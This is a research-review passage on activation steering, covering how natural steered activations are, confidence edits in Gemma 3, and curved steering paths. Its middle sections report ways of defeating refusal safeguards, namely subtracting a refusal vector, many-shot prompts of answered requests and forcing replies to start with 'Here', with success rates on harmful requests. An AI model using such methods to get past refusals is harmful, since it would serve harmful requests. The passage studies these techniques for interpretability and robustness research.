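Experiments with SipIt give some evidence about the distance between steered and natural activations. SipIt reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one whose activation matches, and moving on to the next position. It recovered prompts from their natural activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

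When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. The steered state had therefore moved away from its own prompt without coming close to another of the same length, so its distance to the nearest state they tested was roughly the size of the steering shift. They didn't compare this distance with σ or with the usual distance between the activations of similar prompts, so it remains unclear how unnatural the steered states were. A related study, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), does use a relative measure. It reports the error between steered and prompted activations as a share of the prompted activations' size.

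Mishra and colleagues also looked for longer prompts with a similar effect. Subtracting a "refusal" vector from a model's activations makes it answer harmful requests, and so can a prompt that starts with many examples of answered requests. With 32 or 64 examples, a small Llama model refused less often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. Adding many examples changes activations in many ways, so the total distance can grow even if the examples and the steering vector have partly the same effect.

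The theorem concerns activations, and different activations can lead to the same text, so a prompt might still bring out the same behaviour as steering. In a comparison of attacks on 572 harmful requests, forcing Llama 3 8B to begin its answer with "Here" stopped it from refusing in 92.8% of cases, and steering did so in 99.0%. In a version trained to withstand perturbations of its activations, forcing "Here" never worked, but steering still succeeded in 91.0% of cases. Success with steering is therefore poor evidence that a given text attack will work, although other prompts might.

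### A check on edits in Gemma 3

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, arrives at the confidence it states in its answers to quiz questions. Edits to its activations suggested that the model stores its confidence at the newline after the answer and retrieves it later. The paper also compared the size of these edits with natural variation.

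To steer the model, one study took the difference between average activations on high- and low-confidence answers, scaled it to 3% of the activation's length, and multiplied it by 2 or 5, giving shifts of 6% or 15%. The study also patched clean activations into runs with corrupted answers, and replaced activations with an average over 100 questions.

For each edit, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the two versions of the activation and the ratio of their lengths. They write that all the edits were well within the natural ranges, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the same measures for pairs of different questions. The table gives their figures for layer 25. Where a cell has two values, the first is for steering towards high confidence and the second towards low confidence.

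| Edit and position | Cosine similarity | Natural 5th percentile | Length ratio | Natural range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering ×2, newline | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.96, 1.04 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Steering ×2, next token | 0.999, 0.998 | 0.997 | 1.04, 0.96 | 0.90–1.11 |
| Steering ×5, newline | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.91, 1.10 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Steering ×5, next token | 0.995, 0.993 | 0.997 | 1.10, 0.91 | 0.90–1.11 |
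| Patching, newline | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Patching, next token | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.90–1.11 |
| Average, newline | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Average, next token | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.90–1.11 |

All the length ratios are within range, but the four cosine similarities for the stronger steering are not. They look close to the limit only because cosines change slowly near 1. At the newline, the limit of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 3.6°, while the stronger steering towards high confidence turned the activation by about 7.3° (a cosine of 0.992), roughly twice as far.

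This doesn't overturn the main finding, because the weaker steering stayed within the ranges and other kinds of edit also pointed to the newline. Edits of similar size at the next token had little effect on confidence, which is evidence against general disruption. But this control can't rule out a hidden pathway that is activated only by an unnatural state at the newline.

Staying within the ranges would not prove that an activation is natural either. All the activations at one position point in nearly the same direction, so their shared part dominates the cosine similarity. Suppose each activation has a shared part of length 100 and a question-specific part of length 4, at right angles to the shared part and to other questions' specific parts. The activations for two questions then have a cosine similarity of 0.998. A shift of 11 in a new direction is almost three times the length of the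 specific part, yet the shifted activation has a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the original.

Another weakness is that the averages in the table have some of the highest cosines and length ratios very close to 1, even though Kumaran and colleagues point out that averaging high- and low-confidence activations doesn't produce a meaningful state of medium confidence. Patching restores an activation from a real run, but the activations around it come from a corrupted one, so the combination may be unnatural even if the patched vector is not. A Mahalanobis distance with a threshold set on separate questions would be a stricter test of each vector, but it would have to cover several positions to detect unnatural combinations.

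### Straight and curved paths

Steering normally moves an activation in a straight line, but the activations a model produces without steering may lie along a curve. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model processes an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from these natural activations. Two other studies test a similar idea by comparing straight paths with paths that follow the natural activations.

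Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve was a loop with the days in order. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre, far from every day.

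The researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. When the path followed the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, but on straight paths it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The table shows the total distance, added up over the path, between the answer probabilities and a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. Lower values mean more natural outputs.

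| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage is expected because the curved path runs through the average activations for the answers in between, so the reverse experiment is useful. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them, without requiring the activations to follow the curve. The activations they found were still closer to the curve than a straight line was. For weekdays, the fit (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24, so natural outputs don't guarantee natural activations.

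Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that steering activations along a straight path can produce the intended average output but the wrong spread. They gave a Llama 3.2 model a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. They then steered the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 at both ends. Halfway along the straight path, the predictions had the intended mean of 500 but were much too spread out. Steering along the curve formed by natural activations kept the standard deviation close to 100.

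Both language-model experiments used tasks with a known order, which makes it possible to fit a curve, but most text has no such order. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead trains a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, on activations and uses it to keep steered activations close to the natural distribution.
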